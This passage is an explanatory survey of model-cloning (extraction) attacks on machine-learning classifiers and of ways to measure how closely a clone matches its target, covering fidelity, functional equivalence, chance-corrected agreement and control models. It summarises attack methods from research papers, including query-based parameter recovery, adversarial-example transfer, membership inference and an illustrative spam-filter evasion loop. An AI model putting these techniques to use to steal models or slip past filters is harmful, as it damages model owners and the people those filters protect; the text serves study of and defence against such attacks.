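# Measuring whether a cloned model resembles its target

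## Model cloning and the three meanings of a successful clone

Model cloning is an attack on a machine-learning model by someone who can use the model but cannot look inside it. The attacker sends it inputs, records the outputs, and trains a second model to behave the same way. For this purpose, a model is a function that takes an input, such as an image, a message or a row of figures, and returns a label or a list of probabilities. Companies often keep a model on their own servers and sell access by the query, so that customers cannot access its parameters (the numbers set during training). But each reply reveals something about the function, and with enough replies an attacker can sometimes reconstruct much of it.

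Model cloning is also known as model stealing or model extraction. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) lists a dozen names for the copy, including substitute, surrogate, knockoff, student model and the plainest, clone. The model under attack is called the target.

Cloning a model can be cheap. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) trained models in their own accounts on the machine-learning web services of Amazon and BigML, then attacked those models from outside. They needed 650 queries to copy a model for handwritten digits on Amazon and 1,150 to copy a decision tree for credit data on BigML. Both copies matched their targets on every input the researchers tried. BigML's minimum charge for a thousand queries was then $0.10 to $5, depending on the subscription.

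Their simplest attack needs no training. A two-class logistic regression multiplies each of its $d$ input features by a weight in $w$, adds a constant $\beta$ and turns the sum into a probability, $p = 1/(1+e^{-(w \cdot x + \beta)})$. Anyone who sees $p$ can compute $\ln(p/(1-p)) = w \cdot x + \beta$, which is a linear equation in the unknowns $w$ and $\beta$. Querying the model at $d+1$ random inputs gives $d+1$ equations, which with high probability are enough to solve for every parameter.

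### Training a clone

Algebra of this kind rarely works on large neural networks, so the attacker usually trains a clone instead, which requires inputs. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) compares 47 papers on cloning image classifiers and sorts these inputs by how close they are to the target's training data. The attacker may have images from the same source, images of the same kind of thing from elsewhere, unrelated images, or only synthetic ones.

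The attacker sends each input to the target and records the reply. Some targets return only the top-ranked label. Others return a probability for every class, which gives the attacker more information. For example, a picture with probability 0.55 for "cat" and 0.44 for "dog" lies near the border between the two classes, but the label "cat" alone would not show this. The attacker then trains their own model on the inputs and replies, treating the replies as correct answers. The query budget is the total number of inputs the attacker may send, whether for training the clone or for checking or adjusting it.

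Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, ran the procedure against a digit classifier that the online service MetaMind had trained for them automatically. They did not know its architecture (the number, type and size of its layers) and saw only its labels. In one version, they started with 100 digits drawn by hand on a laptop trackpad. They used the target to label these, trained a clone on the labels, and then made a new image from each old one by shifting its pixels slightly in the direction that most changed the clone's output. These new images tend to fall close to where the label changes, and additional labels are most informative there. Each round doubled the set, which reached about 6,400 images after six rounds.

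The resulting clone classified 67.00% of test digits correctly, compared with 94.97% for the target. That would be a failure for anyone who wanted a free digit reader, but Papernot and colleagues wanted the clone for a different purpose, and it served that purpose rather well.

### Theft and reconnaissance

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) separates two motives for cloning a model. One is theft, where the attacker wants to use the model without paying for it or for the data and computing time that went into it. The other is reconnaissance, where the attacker wants to study the clone to attack the target.

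A thief wants a clone that gives correct answers, even where the target gives wrong ones. Jagielski and colleagues tested this kind of theft on a target trained on a billion Instagram pictures. Their attacker had about 130,000 unlabeled pictures from ImageNet, a public collection in 1,000 classes. A clone trained on the target's probabilities for those pictures had the right class among its five best guesses 86.17% of the time, compared with 85.10% for the same network trained on ImageNet's own labels. The attacker therefore gained about one percentage point of accuracy from the target's training on the Instagram pictures. A thief would count that as success, regardless of whether the clone also repeats the target's mistakes.

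Reconnaissance is most often done to make adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets them wrong. These examples frequently transfer, meaning that an input altered to fool one model also fools another. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) credits Szegedy and colleagues with first observing this. The standard ways of making adversarial examples require the model's parameters, which an outsider has for the clone but not for the target.

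This was Papernot and colleagues' goal. They altered 10,000 test digits using only their clones, and the target misclassified up to 78.72% of the images made with the clone that was 67% accurate. For a clone that started from 150 standard test digits and reached 81.20% accuracy, the misclassification rate was 84.24%.

Another kind of reconnaissance is membership inference, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record, such as a patient's file, was in the training data. The evidence is how confident the model is about that record, so a clone that gets the label right helps only if it also closely reproduces the target's confidence. Attackers doing reconnaissance are all interested in the target's peculiarities, including its mistakes.

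### Accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence

Each motive has its own measure of success. Write $f$ for the target, $g$ for the clone, and $\hat f(x)$ and $\hat g(x)$ for the labels they rank highest on input $x$. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the clone gives the correct label $y$:

$$\text{Accuracy}(g) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D_A}\left[\hat g(x) = y\right]$$

Here $D_A$ is the distribution of inputs and correct labels that the task presents. The target does not appear in the formula.

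Fidelity, which some researchers call agreement, is the share of inputs on which clone and target give the same answer, right or wrong. In the general form that Jagielski and colleagues use, it is

$$\text{Fidelity}(g,f) = \Pr_{x\sim D_F}\left[S(g(x), f(x))\right]$$

where $D_F$ is a chosen distribution of inputs and $S$ is a chosen rule for when two outputs count as the same. The usual rule is $\hat g(x) = \hat f(x)$, the same top label. Correct answers do not appear in this formula.

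Functional equivalence is the limiting case:

$$g(x) = f(x) \quad \text{for every possible input } x$$

A functionally equivalent clone has fidelity 1 under every distribution and every similarity rule.

Experimenters estimate a clone's accuracy by counting its correct predictions on a test set, and its fidelity by counting how often it agrees with the target. The two can differ when the target makes mistakes. For example, a target might separate ten crosses from ten dots with a straight line that leaves two of each on the wrong side, so it classifies 16 of the 20 points correctly. A clone that learns a slightly different line but misclassifies the same four points has 80% accuracy and 100% fidelity. A second clone that learns a line separating all twenty points correctly has 100% accuracy but 80% fidelity, because it disagrees with the target on the four points the target gets wrong. Jagielski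 and Papernot (2020) illustrate a similar case in *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* and note that a thief would choose the second clone and a reconnaissance attacker the first.

A clone with perfect accuracy has a fidelity equal to the target's accuracy, so no clone can score 100% on both measures unless the target is also perfect. The second clone's 80% is not evidence of copying, because a model that learned the task from other data, without any of the target's answers, could score the same.

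Researchers have not always kept fidelity and accuracy separate. Batina and colleagues recovered a network's weights from the electromagnetic signals of the chip that ran it. Jagielski and colleagues later wanted to compare one of their attacks with this work, but they could not compare fidelity because the earlier work reported only the copy's accuracy. That accuracy was similar to the original's, but two models with similar accuracy can make quite different mistakes.

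### Fidelity depends on the inputs and on what counts as the same answer

The first clone in the example agrees with the target on all twenty points, but its line differs from the target's. The clone and target disagree on inputs that fall between the two lines. None of the twenty points falls there, so the disagreement does not lower the clone's measured fidelity. It may matter a great deal to a reconnaissance attacker, who makes an adversarial example by pushing an input across the border. An input that has just crossed the clone's line may not have crossed the target's.

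A fidelity figure therefore means little unless we know which inputs it was measured on. In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues measured disagreement both on test data that resembled the training data and on inputs drawn uniformly from the whole input space. The results can differ widely between kinds of input. Jagielski and colleagues repeated a cloning attack on a classifier of small clothing pictures, changing only the random choices made in training, and measured how often the resulting models agreed. The models agreed on 93.4% of ordinary test pictures, 67.1% of adversarial examples and 60.2% of images made of uniformly random pixels.

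The same experiment gave a rough upper limit on the agreement that training can achieve. Even when the experimenters fixed the starting weights and the order of the data, leaving only small irregularities in the graphics processor's arithmetic, agreement on test pictures rose to just 93.7%. An attacker who retrains on the target's answers should expect some disagreement, however much they know about the target. The amount will vary with the task, and results from one clothing dataset aren't enough to predict it.

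Measured similarity also depends on how the outputs are compared. Suppose the target gives a picture probabilities of 0.51 for "cat" and 0.49 for "dog". If only the top labels are compared, a clone that returns 0.99 and 0.01 agrees with the target, while one that returns 0.49 and 0.51 disagrees, even though its probabilities are much closer. To compare probabilities directly, Tramèr and colleagues used the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists. It is 0.48 for the first clone and 0.02 for the second. A thief who needs only labels can reasonably ignore this distance, but it matters more to someone preparing a membership inference attack.

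### Why identical weights are the wrong goal

No number of queries can establish that a clone has the same weights as its target, because many different sets of weights produce exactly the same function. Jagielski and colleagues call matching the weights a "strawman" goal for this reason.

Networks with different parameters can compute the same function. One reason is that the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, doesn't change the output, so a single layer of 32 neurons has about $2.6 \times 10^{35}$ equivalent orderings. A second reason is that neurons can be rescaled. Many networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias doubles its output, and halving its outgoing weights cancels the change.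 Any other positive factor works too. Adding neurons that never contribute to the output also leaves the function unchanged. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) therefore defines the attacker's task as finding an equivalent network, whatever its parameters.

A researcher who has both sets of weights can try to undo the reordering and rescaling before comparing them. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, did this by matching neurons in pairs and computing a scale factor for each pair. For some networks the matching failed, even though the clone's and target's outputs were within $2^{-45}$ of each other on a billion inputs. Carlini and his colleagues suspect that networks can be equivalent in other ways that nobody has catalogued.

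A clone can also have nearly all the right weights and still behave differently from its target. One attack by Jagielski and colleagues computes weights directly instead of training, and roughly one in 10,000 of its estimates was wrong. A single wrong weight should do little harm by itself, but the attack also used it to work out the neuron's bias, a constant that enters every calculation the neuron performs, so the error spread. In the worst case, a network with 128 hidden neurons had only 80% fidelity. Further training, with the recovered first-layer weights held fixed, raised this to 99.75%.

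### Why nobody can certify equivalence by sampling

That leaves behaviour, which in practice can only be compared on a sample of inputs because there are too many to check them all. Papernot and colleagues point out that an input with $M$ components, each taking one of $K$ values, has $K^M$ possible settings. A digit image of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 grey levels has about $10^{1888}$.

If a clone and its target agree on 10,000 inputs drawn independently from some distribution, then with 95% confidence they disagree on less than about 0.03% of inputs from that distribution. Some of the small networks that Jagielski and colleagues recovered agreed with their targets on all 10,000 images of a standard digit test set, so this bound applies to similar digits. It doesn't cover any other inputs, and even for digits it allows some disagreement.

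Jagielski and colleagues show how much a sample can miss by constructing a family of ReLU networks that return zero almost everywhere. Suppose each input feature can take $p$ values. Three ReLU neurons can form a bump, an output above zero only while one chosen feature lies in a narrow range. Scale $k$ such bumps to a height of at most 1, add them, subtract $k-1$ and set any negative result to zero. The output is then above zero only when all $k$ features lie in their ranges, which happens on at most a share $p^{-k}$ of the input space. With ten 8-bit pixels, that is about one input in $10^{24}$. Each query that returns zero rules out only one of the $p^k$ possible positions for this nonzero region, so in the worst case the attacker needs on the order of $p^k$ queries. A "clone" that always returns zero would almost certainly pass any sampled test of practical size. The example shows that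 certifying equivalence from samples requires some assumption about the target. It doesn't estimate how often sampling fails, because training is unlikely to produce such a network by accident.

Jagielski and colleagues prove that testing two networks for functional equivalence is NP-hard, even with access to both sets of weights. Roughly, NP-hard means that no known method solves every instance in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. Their proof starts from the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list $v_1, \dots, v_d$ add up to exactly $T$. One network returns zero for every input. The other takes a string of zeros and ones that marks which numbers to include, adds up the marked numbers, and returns a positive value if the sum is $T$ and zero otherwise. The two networks are equivalent exactly when no subset adds up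 to $T$, so a fast general test for equivalence would also solve subset-sum quickly.

### A weaker definition that researchers can measure

Carlini and colleagues replaced perfect equivalence with a version that tolerates small errors. Two models $f$ and $g$ are $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs $S$ if

$$\Pr_{x \in S}\left[\,|f(x) - g(x)| \le \varepsilon\,\right] \ge 1 - \delta$$

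$\varepsilon$ is the largest gap between outputs that we ignore, and $\delta$ is the largest share of inputs on which the gap may exceed $\varepsilon$. If both are zero, the outputs must be identical throughout $S$.

For $\delta = 10^{-9}$, they drew a billion inputs and took the largest gap they saw. At 95% confidence, this shows only that at most about three in a billion inputs have a larger gap, but the difference hardly matters here. Sampling doesn't help for $\delta = 0$, and the exact problem is NP-hard, so they computed upper bounds from the two sets of weights. One method aligns the weights and calculates how far their differences could grow from layer to layer. The other treats the whole comparison as an optimisation program, which is nearly exact but feasible only for small networks.

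The two settings can give quite different results for the same clone. Carlini and colleagues applied both to an earlier attack by Rolnick and Körding on a toy network of 210 parameters. The largest gap on the billion samples was about 0.0008, while the worst-case bound was about 0.09, more than a hundred times larger. Carlini and colleagues' own attack did far better. It used about three million queries on a digit network of about 100,000 parameters, and the sampled and worst-case figures were both below one ten-millionth. That is about as close as the field has come to demonstrating equivalence for a network of that size, but the experimenters needed the target's weights to check it, and a real attacker has only queries.

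It also relied on the strong assumptions that the attacker knew the architecture, could submit arbitrary inputs, and received raw outputs at high precision. Later work relaxes some of these. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) extends the definition to targets that return only labels, though the number of queries its attack needs doubles with every added neuron. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) keeps the definition of Carlini and colleagues for the same label-only setting and still assumes a known architecture. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) says that almost all attacks of this type make that assumption, and describes functional equivalence as the hardest goal in cloning. For a clone made by ordinary training, the realistic claims are about accuracy and fidelity.

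### When the attack works but the clone is in doubt

Reconnaissance attackers often report neither, only that the attack worked. Suppose an attacker trains a clone of a spam filter and uses it to disguise a batch of messages. The filter catches most of the first batch. The attacker notes which messages got through, strengthens the disguise, trains a second clone with a different architecture, and sends another batch. They keep whatever worked best and repeat the process until nine messages in ten reach the inbox. Papernot and colleagues mention a mild form of this when they suggest that an attacker might train several clones and select the one with the highest attack success.

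The attack is a real problem for the filter's owner, but its success is weak evidence that the clone resembles the filter. The clone could be inaccurate. In a second experiment by Papernot and colleagues, on traffic signs, adversarial examples from a clone with 60.12% accuracy transferred at least as well as those from clones with 71.42%. The clone may resemble the target only in doing the same task, since *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) treats any model that solves the same classification problem as a usable base for such attacks. The clone may also have been unnecessary. Oliynyk and colleagues distinguish between attacks that rely on transfer from a clone and attacks that adjust the altered input by trial and error, using the target's replies. The second kind needs no clone. The spam attacker combined the two, so the nine-in-ten figure could have been the same even if the clone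 had supplied only a starting point.

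## How much agreement an unrelated model would reach

Two models that are good at the same task agree on most inputs, even if neither has learned from the other. If two digit readers are each 95% accurate, each is wrong on 5% of the images, so both must be right on at least 90% of them. A fidelity of 90% between these two models is therefore no evidence of copying.

To find out how much of a clone's fidelity comes from imitation, we need to know how often it would agree with the target without imitating it. We can calculate this from the two models' accuracies, or we can train a control model the same way as the clone, but without the target's answers, and measure how often it agrees with the target. The calculation requires no extra training but usually gives too low a figure.

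### Agreement expected from accuracy alone

Let $a$ be the target's accuracy, $b$ the clone's accuracy and $k$ the number of classes. Assume that the two models' errors are independent, so the clone is equally likely to be wrong on an image whether or not the target is. Both models are then right on a share $ab$ of the images and both wrong on a share $(1-a)(1-b)$.

When both are wrong, they may still choose the same wrong label. There are $k-1$ wrong labels, and if each model spreads its errors evenly over them, the clone picks the target's wrong label with probability $1/(k-1)$. The expected agreement is therefore

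$$E = ab + \frac{(1-a)(1-b)}{k-1}$$

For the two digit readers, this is $0.9025 + 0.0025/9$, or about 90.3%. If $F$ is the fidelity actually observed, the chance-corrected agreement is

$$\kappa = \frac{F - E}{1 - E}$$

The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. The score is 1 for models that always agree, 0 for models that agree as often as they would if their errors were independent, and negative for models that agree less often than that.

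This correction comes from *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), which compares language models. The paper adapts it from error consistency, a measure that *Beyond accuracy* (2020) applies to image classifiers and human observers. Error consistency counts two models as agreeing whenever both are right or both are wrong, so two models that were always wrong in different ways would get a perfect score. Goel and colleagues count different wrong answers as disagreement, which is why their formula divides by $k-1$.

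Their full measure also replaces matching labels with the chance that two models would match if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. This is awkward for judging clones because even a perfect clone can score below 1. For example, a target that gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 would match an exact copy of itself only 52% of the time ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$). The version with labels would give that copy a score of 1.

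Cohen's kappa, an older measure of agreement between human raters, has the same form but a different $E$, calculated from how often each rater uses each label. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten equally common classes, an accurate model uses each label about a tenth of the time. Cohen's $E$ is then about 10%, the rate at which two models would agree if their labels didn't depend on the pictures. Competent classifiers agree far more often than that, so almost any of them would look like a clone.

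### What the correction does to real clones

Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, cloned three CIFAR-10 classifiers using only the labels they returned. Two of the targets were ResNet-34 networks with about 21 million parameters each, one trained from random weights and the other from weights pretrained on ImageNet. The third was SimpleNet, which has about 5 million parameters and was also trained from random weights. The ResNet-34 clones all started from ImageNet weights, and the SimpleNet clones started from random ones.

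The table shows results for 45,000 queries, all pictures from the CIFAR-10 training data. The accuracies and fidelities are from Oliynyk and colleagues, and the last three columns are calculated from their figures. The test set had 10,000 pictures.

| Target (accuracy) | Clone (accuracy) | Fidelity | Expected agreement | Chance-corrected agreement | Target's mistakes repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
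| ResNet-34, from scratch (93.61%) | ResNet-34 (96.67%) | 93.50% | 90.5% | 0.31 | 135 of 639 |
| SimpleNet (91.76%) | SimpleNet (90.27%) | 90.61% | 82.9% | 0.45 | 359 of 824 |
| SimpleNet (91.76%) | ResNet-34 (96.29%) | 91.95% | 88.4% | 0.31 | 160 of 824 |
| ResNet-34, from ImageNet weights (97.14%) | ResNet-34 (96.49%) | 96.84% | 93.7% | 0.50 | 147 of 286 |

In the first row, $ab$ is $0.9361 \times 0.9667 = 0.9049$, and the chance of matching wrong answers adds only 0.0002. Independent errors would therefore give 90.5% agreement. The observed 93.50% is 3.0 points higher, out of a possible 9.5 points, so the score is 0.31.

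The clone in the first row has a raw fidelity almost three percentage points higher than the SimpleNet clone in the second, but a lower chance-corrected score, 0.31 compared with 0.45. The second and third rows are easier to compare because they share a target. The ResNet-34 clone agrees with SimpleNet slightly more often than the SimpleNet clone does, but it repeats fewer than half as many of SimpleNet's mistakes. The clone in the last row ranks first on both measures, so the correction doesn't always change the order.

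Assuming that errors are spread evenly is a simplification, since a model that misclassifies a cat is more likely to label it "dog" than "truck". The assumption makes little difference here, because even if two wrong answers always matched, the scores in the first two rows would be 0.30 and 0.43.

Oliynyk and colleagues also split the agreement by whether the target was right. The clone in the first row matched 98.44% of the target's correct answers but only 21.13% of its mistakes. Of the 639 pictures that the target got wrong, the clone gave the same wrong answer on 135, a different wrong answer on 52 and the correct answer on 452. This clone would serve a thief well, but a reconnaissance attacker who wanted the target's peculiarities would get only about a fifth of them. The SimpleNet clone of SimpleNet matched fewer of the correct answers (94.83%) but more of the mistakes (43.57%).

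A clone that is more accurate than its target can't have a perfect score. The clone in the first row is 3.06 points more accurate, so it must disagree with the target on at least 3.06% of the pictures, and its chance-corrected score can't exceed about 0.68. The limit for the SimpleNet clone in the second row is 0.91. The low score in the first row is therefore partly due to the clone's higher accuracy, which is itself a difference from the target.

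More queries made this clone better at the task but no more similar to its target in its errors. Between 20,000 and 45,000 queries, its fidelity rose from 92.39% to 93.50%, while its chance-corrected score fell from 0.33 to 0.31. It repeated 205 of the target's mistakes after 1,000 queries but 135 at the end. A likely reason is that the target had been trained on the pictures the attacker used as queries. Networks usually label their own training data almost perfectly, so the attacker may have collected little more than the correct answers.

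Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that the target's accuracy limits the clone's fidelity. This is roughly true for clones that learn few of the target's mistakes, but a clone's fidelity can exceed the target's accuracy. The ResNet-34 clone of SimpleNet, for example, has a fidelity of 91.95%, just above SimpleNet's accuracy of 91.76%.

### Why independent errors are too low a baseline

Errors are rarely independent, because some inputs are hard for almost everyone. In a two-class task, for example, every model might get the easiest 90% of the pictures right. On the other 10%, each model might be right half the time, independently of the others. Every model would then be 95% accurate, and the formula would predict that any two agree on 90.5% of the pictures. They would actually agree on 95%, giving a chance-corrected score of 0.47 even though neither had copied the other.

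Real models behave much like this. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 ImageNet classifiers, including AlexNet and VGG, in all 2,145 pairs. For each pair, they measured how often the two models were both right or both wrong. The average was 0.85, compared with the 0.62 expected if their errors had been independent.

Putting those averages into the correction gives $(0.85-0.62)/(1-0.62)$, or about 0.61. By the same right-or-wrong measure, the clones in the first two rows of the table score about 0.36 and 0.51, so ordinary ImageNet models resemble one another more than those clones resemble their targets. The comparison is rough, since ImageNet has a thousand classes and the models make many more errors on it, but it shows that a score of 0.3 or 0.5 could arise without copying.

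*Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) compares the same 66 models in pairs. For each pair, it reports the share of pictures that the less accurate model gets right and the more accurate one gets wrong. If errors were independent, this share would be about 18% for two models with the group's average accuracy of 75.6%. The actual share was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for about three quarters of them. The more accurate models therefore mostly fail on pictures that the less accurate ones also get wrong. Goel and colleagues find overlapping mistakes among language models too.

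The formula is still useful for removing the part of fidelity that accuracy alone explains. A score near zero suggests that the clone has picked up little of the target's particular behaviour on those inputs. A positive score could come from imitation, hard inputs, or both, and we can't tell which from the accuracies.

### Control models

A control model is tested on the same hard inputs as the clone, so its agreement with the target includes the mistakes that many models share. For a fair comparison, it should have the same architecture, starting weights, training inputs and training procedure as the clone, and differ only in the answers it learns from. For example, if a ResNet-34 clone starts from ImageNet weights, the control should too. Otherwise, the comparison mixes the effect of the target's answers with the effect of ImageNet pretraining.

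Jagielski and colleagues had such a control in their attack on the Instagram-trained classifier. They trained a ResNet-v2-50 network on all 1.3 million ImageNet training pictures, once with ImageNet's ordinary labels (the control) and once with the target's probabilities (the clone). They then measured top-5 fidelity, a looser kind of agreement based on a model's five best guesses. The control reached 93.93% without ever seeing an answer from the target, and the clone reached 94.64%.

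The control thus fell 6.07 percentage points short of full agreement, and the target's answers removed 0.71 points, or about 12%, of that shortfall. They helped the larger ResNet-v2-200 more, raising its top-5 fidelity from 95.11% to 96.24% and removing about 23% of its shortfall.

The target's answers also made the clones more accurate, so even these gains in fidelity aren't purely imitation. ResNet-v2-50 gained 0.55 points of top-5 accuracy, which could account for most of its 0.71-point gain in fidelity. ResNet-v2-200 gained 0.56 points of accuracy and 1.13 of fidelity, so about half of its extra agreement probably comes from something else. When a clone and its control differ in accuracy, comparing their chance-corrected scores is also useful.

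In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) tested what an attacker gains from the target's outputs. They attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier and a model for MNLI, a task about the logical relation between two sentences. For each target, they trained one clone on its probabilities, another on its labels alone, and a control model on the true labels. The three models were almost equally accurate, whatever share of the target's training data the attacker had. With 30% of that data, the clones also learned no faster than the control.

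On CIFAR-10, an attacker with half of the training pictures used a target with 95.54% accuracy to train a clone that reached 92.09%. The control did about as well, so the attacker had mainly obtained labels for pictures they already had. The target's probabilities gave some advantage when the attacker had only around 5% of the training data, but this advantage disappeared as the share grew.

Shafran and colleagues point out that an attacker can also buy labels. They estimate that labelling all 60,000 CIFAR-10 pictures through Amazon would cost $2,400. One attack that uses only synthetic pictures needs about 20 million queries, so it would save money only if each query cost less than $0.00012.

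These results are about accuracy, so they are more relevant to theft than to resemblance. To measure resemblance, the experimenter has to compare the control's answers with the target's, as Jagielski and colleagues did.

Their comparison has a weakness, though, because the clone learned from probabilities and the control from single labels. Spreading probability over several classes can change how a network trains, whatever the probabilities are. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) separates this effect from that of the particular probabilities. Knowledge distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Cloning by training is the same technique used without the consent of the teacher's owner.

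Mason-Williams and colleagues compare each student with two controls. The first learns from the true labels, starting from the same weights as the teacher but seeing the data in a different order. The second trains exactly like the student, but with a uniform distribution in place of the teacher's probabilities. With ten classes, each class gets a probability of 0.1, so these probabilities carry no information about the teacher. The researchers count a result as transfer from the teacher only if, on most of their measures, the student is significantly closer to the teacher than both controls are.

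They trained more than 4,000 models on images, audio and text. The uniform control often improved accuracy more than the real teacher did, so higher accuracy can be weak evidence that a student has learned something particular to its teacher. Students became more similar to their teachers in some settings, but often only slightly. In the main experiments, students shared the teacher's starting weights, an advantage most attackers lack. But they also learned partly from the true labels, which may have pulled them away from the teacher's mistakes. The results are therefore better evidence that controls are needed than of how well a typical attack works.

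To see where any extra agreement comes from, Mason-Williams and colleagues calculate the gain over the control separately for inputs that the teacher gets right and wrong:

$$\Delta_{\text{correct}} = A_{\text{correct}}(\text{clone}) - A_{\text{correct}}(\text{control})$$

$$\Delta_{\text{incorrect}} = A_{\text{incorrect}}(\text{clone}) - A_{\text{incorrect}}(\text{control})$$

Here $A_{\text{correct}}$ is the share of the teacher's correct answers that a model matches, and $A_{\text{incorrect}}$ is the share of the teacher's mistakes that it matches. When transfer was substantial, the gain in agreement was usually larger on the mistakes. Mason-Williams and colleagues consider this a safety concern because a student may inherit its teacher's errors more than its knowledge.

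Mason-Williams and colleagues report the gain over a control, while Oliynyk and colleagues report total agreement. This difference may explain why their results seem to conflict, since the clones in Oliynyk and colleagues matched the target's correct answers far better than its mistakes. Suppose a control for the first clone in the table had matched 98% of the target's correct answers and 12% of its mistakes. The clone matched 98.44% and 21.13%, so its gains would be 0.44 and 9.13 points. The control would have left only two points to gain on the correct answers, so most of the gain had to be on the mistakes. This limit may explain some of the asymmetry that worries Mason-Williams and colleagues.

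If an attacker's synthetic images have no true labels, the experimenter can train the control on the outputs of a second model, trained separately for the same task and about as accurate as the target. This control is useful even when true labels exist. The second model can return probabilities and make errors just as the target does, so any difference between clone and control comes from which model supplied the outputs.

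### The retraining ceiling

A control provides a baseline for agreement, but 100% is often an unrealistic maximum. In Jagielski and colleagues' experiment on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, repeated runs of the same attack produced clones that agreed with one another on only 93.4% of test pictures. An attacker using this method can't choose which of these clones they get, so 93.4% is a sensible ceiling for judging any one of them.

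The models in this experiment were about 90% accurate, so independent errors would have given 81.1% agreement. The chance-corrected ceiling is then $(0.934-0.811)/(1-0.811)$, or about 0.65, so even two runs of the same attack, with the same answers from the target, fall well short of 1. Jagielski and colleagues found that the clones agreed most often on typical examples of each class, which suggests that the remaining disagreement is mostly on unusual pictures.

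The ceiling is much lower on other inputs, at 67.1% for adversarial examples and 60.2% for uniform noise. Using the same starting weights and data order as the target raised these figures to 73.6% and 65.7% but barely changed agreement on ordinary test pictures. Random choices in training therefore affect agreement most on inputs unlike the training data. A clone that agrees with its target on 65% of adversarial examples would look poor next to a ceiling of 93.4% but be close to the best this method can do. The ceiling and the control must therefore use the same test inputs as the clone. On noise they are the only baselines, because the chance formula needs accuracies and noise has no correct labels.

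The control and the ceiling can be combined in a scaled score:

$$\text{Scaled score} = \frac{\text{clone} - \text{control}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{control}}$$

Each term is an agreement rate on the same inputs. The first two are how often the clone and the control agree with the target, and the ceiling is how often repeated runs of the attack agree with each other. If a clothing clone had a fidelity of 92% and its control 89%, with a ceiling of 93.4%, the scaled score would be $3/4.4$, or 0.68. Training on the target's answers would have closed about two thirds of the gap between the control, which was not trained on them, and the ceiling.

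Jagielski and colleagues measured the control on ImageNet and the ceiling on Fashion-MNIST, so we can't calculate a full scaled score for either dataset. Setting the ImageNet ceiling at 100% gives scores of 0.12 for ResNet-v2-50 and 0.23 for ResNet-v2-200. These are minimum values, since any lower ceiling above the control's agreement would raise them.

A clone can exceed the ceiling, which gives it a scaled score above 1. For example, if two clones each differ from the target on a different 3% of inputs, each has a fidelity of 97%, but they agree with each other on only about 94%. Jagielski and colleagues say that an attacker couldn't exceed about 93.4%, which is a stronger claim than this reasoning supports. Attacks that compute the weights directly, such as that of Carlini and colleagues, also avoid the randomness of training and can come much closer to the target. The ceiling is a reference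 point for one training method, so a different method needs a new ceiling.

### When the target makes almost no mistakes

All of these measures work poorly when the target is nearly perfect. If the target is always right, then $a = 1$, and the clone agrees with it exactly when the clone is right. Fidelity and expected agreement both equal $b$, so the chance-corrected score is 0 for any clone that makes at least one error, even if the clone learned everything it knows from the target. For a clone that makes no errors, the score is undefined (0/0).

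The scaled score fails less obviously, which may make it more misleading. Suppose a digit reader is wrong on 20 of 10,000 test images. A clone disagrees with it on 25 images, a control on 30, and two runs of the attack disagree with each other on 20. The three agreement rates are 99.75%, 99.70% and 99.80%, so the scaled score is 0.5. The clone appears to have closed half of a gap that is only ten images wide.

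Suppose also that 15 of the clone's disagreements with the target are on images where the control disagrees too. That leaves 10 images where only the clone disagrees and 15 where only the control does. The difference is 5 images, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{10+15} = 5$. A 95% interval for the scaled score would run from about −0.5 to 1.5, even if we treated the ceiling as exactly known. The result is compatible with no imitation and with a clone better than the ceiling. Narrowing the interval to about 0.1 either side of the estimate would take roughly a million test images. The experimenter would also have to train several clones and controls, because each training run gives a slightly different result.

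On these test images, the clone can copy almost nothing from the target except correct answers, which the control can learn elsewhere. A low or uncertain score here therefore doesn't mean the clone failed to copy the target. Harder inputs may reveal more if the target makes mistakes on them or competent models disagree about them.

If the target returns probabilities, the experimenter can also compare those. Two digit classifiers may both answer "7" while one ranks "1" second and the other ranks "9" second. Mason-Williams and colleagues measure the distance between the two models' lists of probabilities and how often the models rank the classes differently. These comparisons also need a control, because almost any model will give "1" a high probability for some sevens.

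## Choosing the inputs on which clone and target are compared

A control model and a retraining ceiling make a fidelity score easier to interpret, but only for the inputs used to compute it. The choice of inputs can matter more than any correction. In one experiment, described below, a clone agreed with its target on 97.5% of one set of pictures and 74% of another.

The usual advice is to test on held-out data, meaning inputs not used for training, tuning or selection before the final measurement. *Careful What You Wish For* (Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães, 2022) applies this to both models, using test pictures that are new to the target as well as to the clone. But a new picture can still closely resemble thousands that the clone was trained on. How much a test reveals depends on whether the experimenter holds out individual inputs, a whole distribution, a class or task, or the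 region near the decision boundary.

### Four things to hold out

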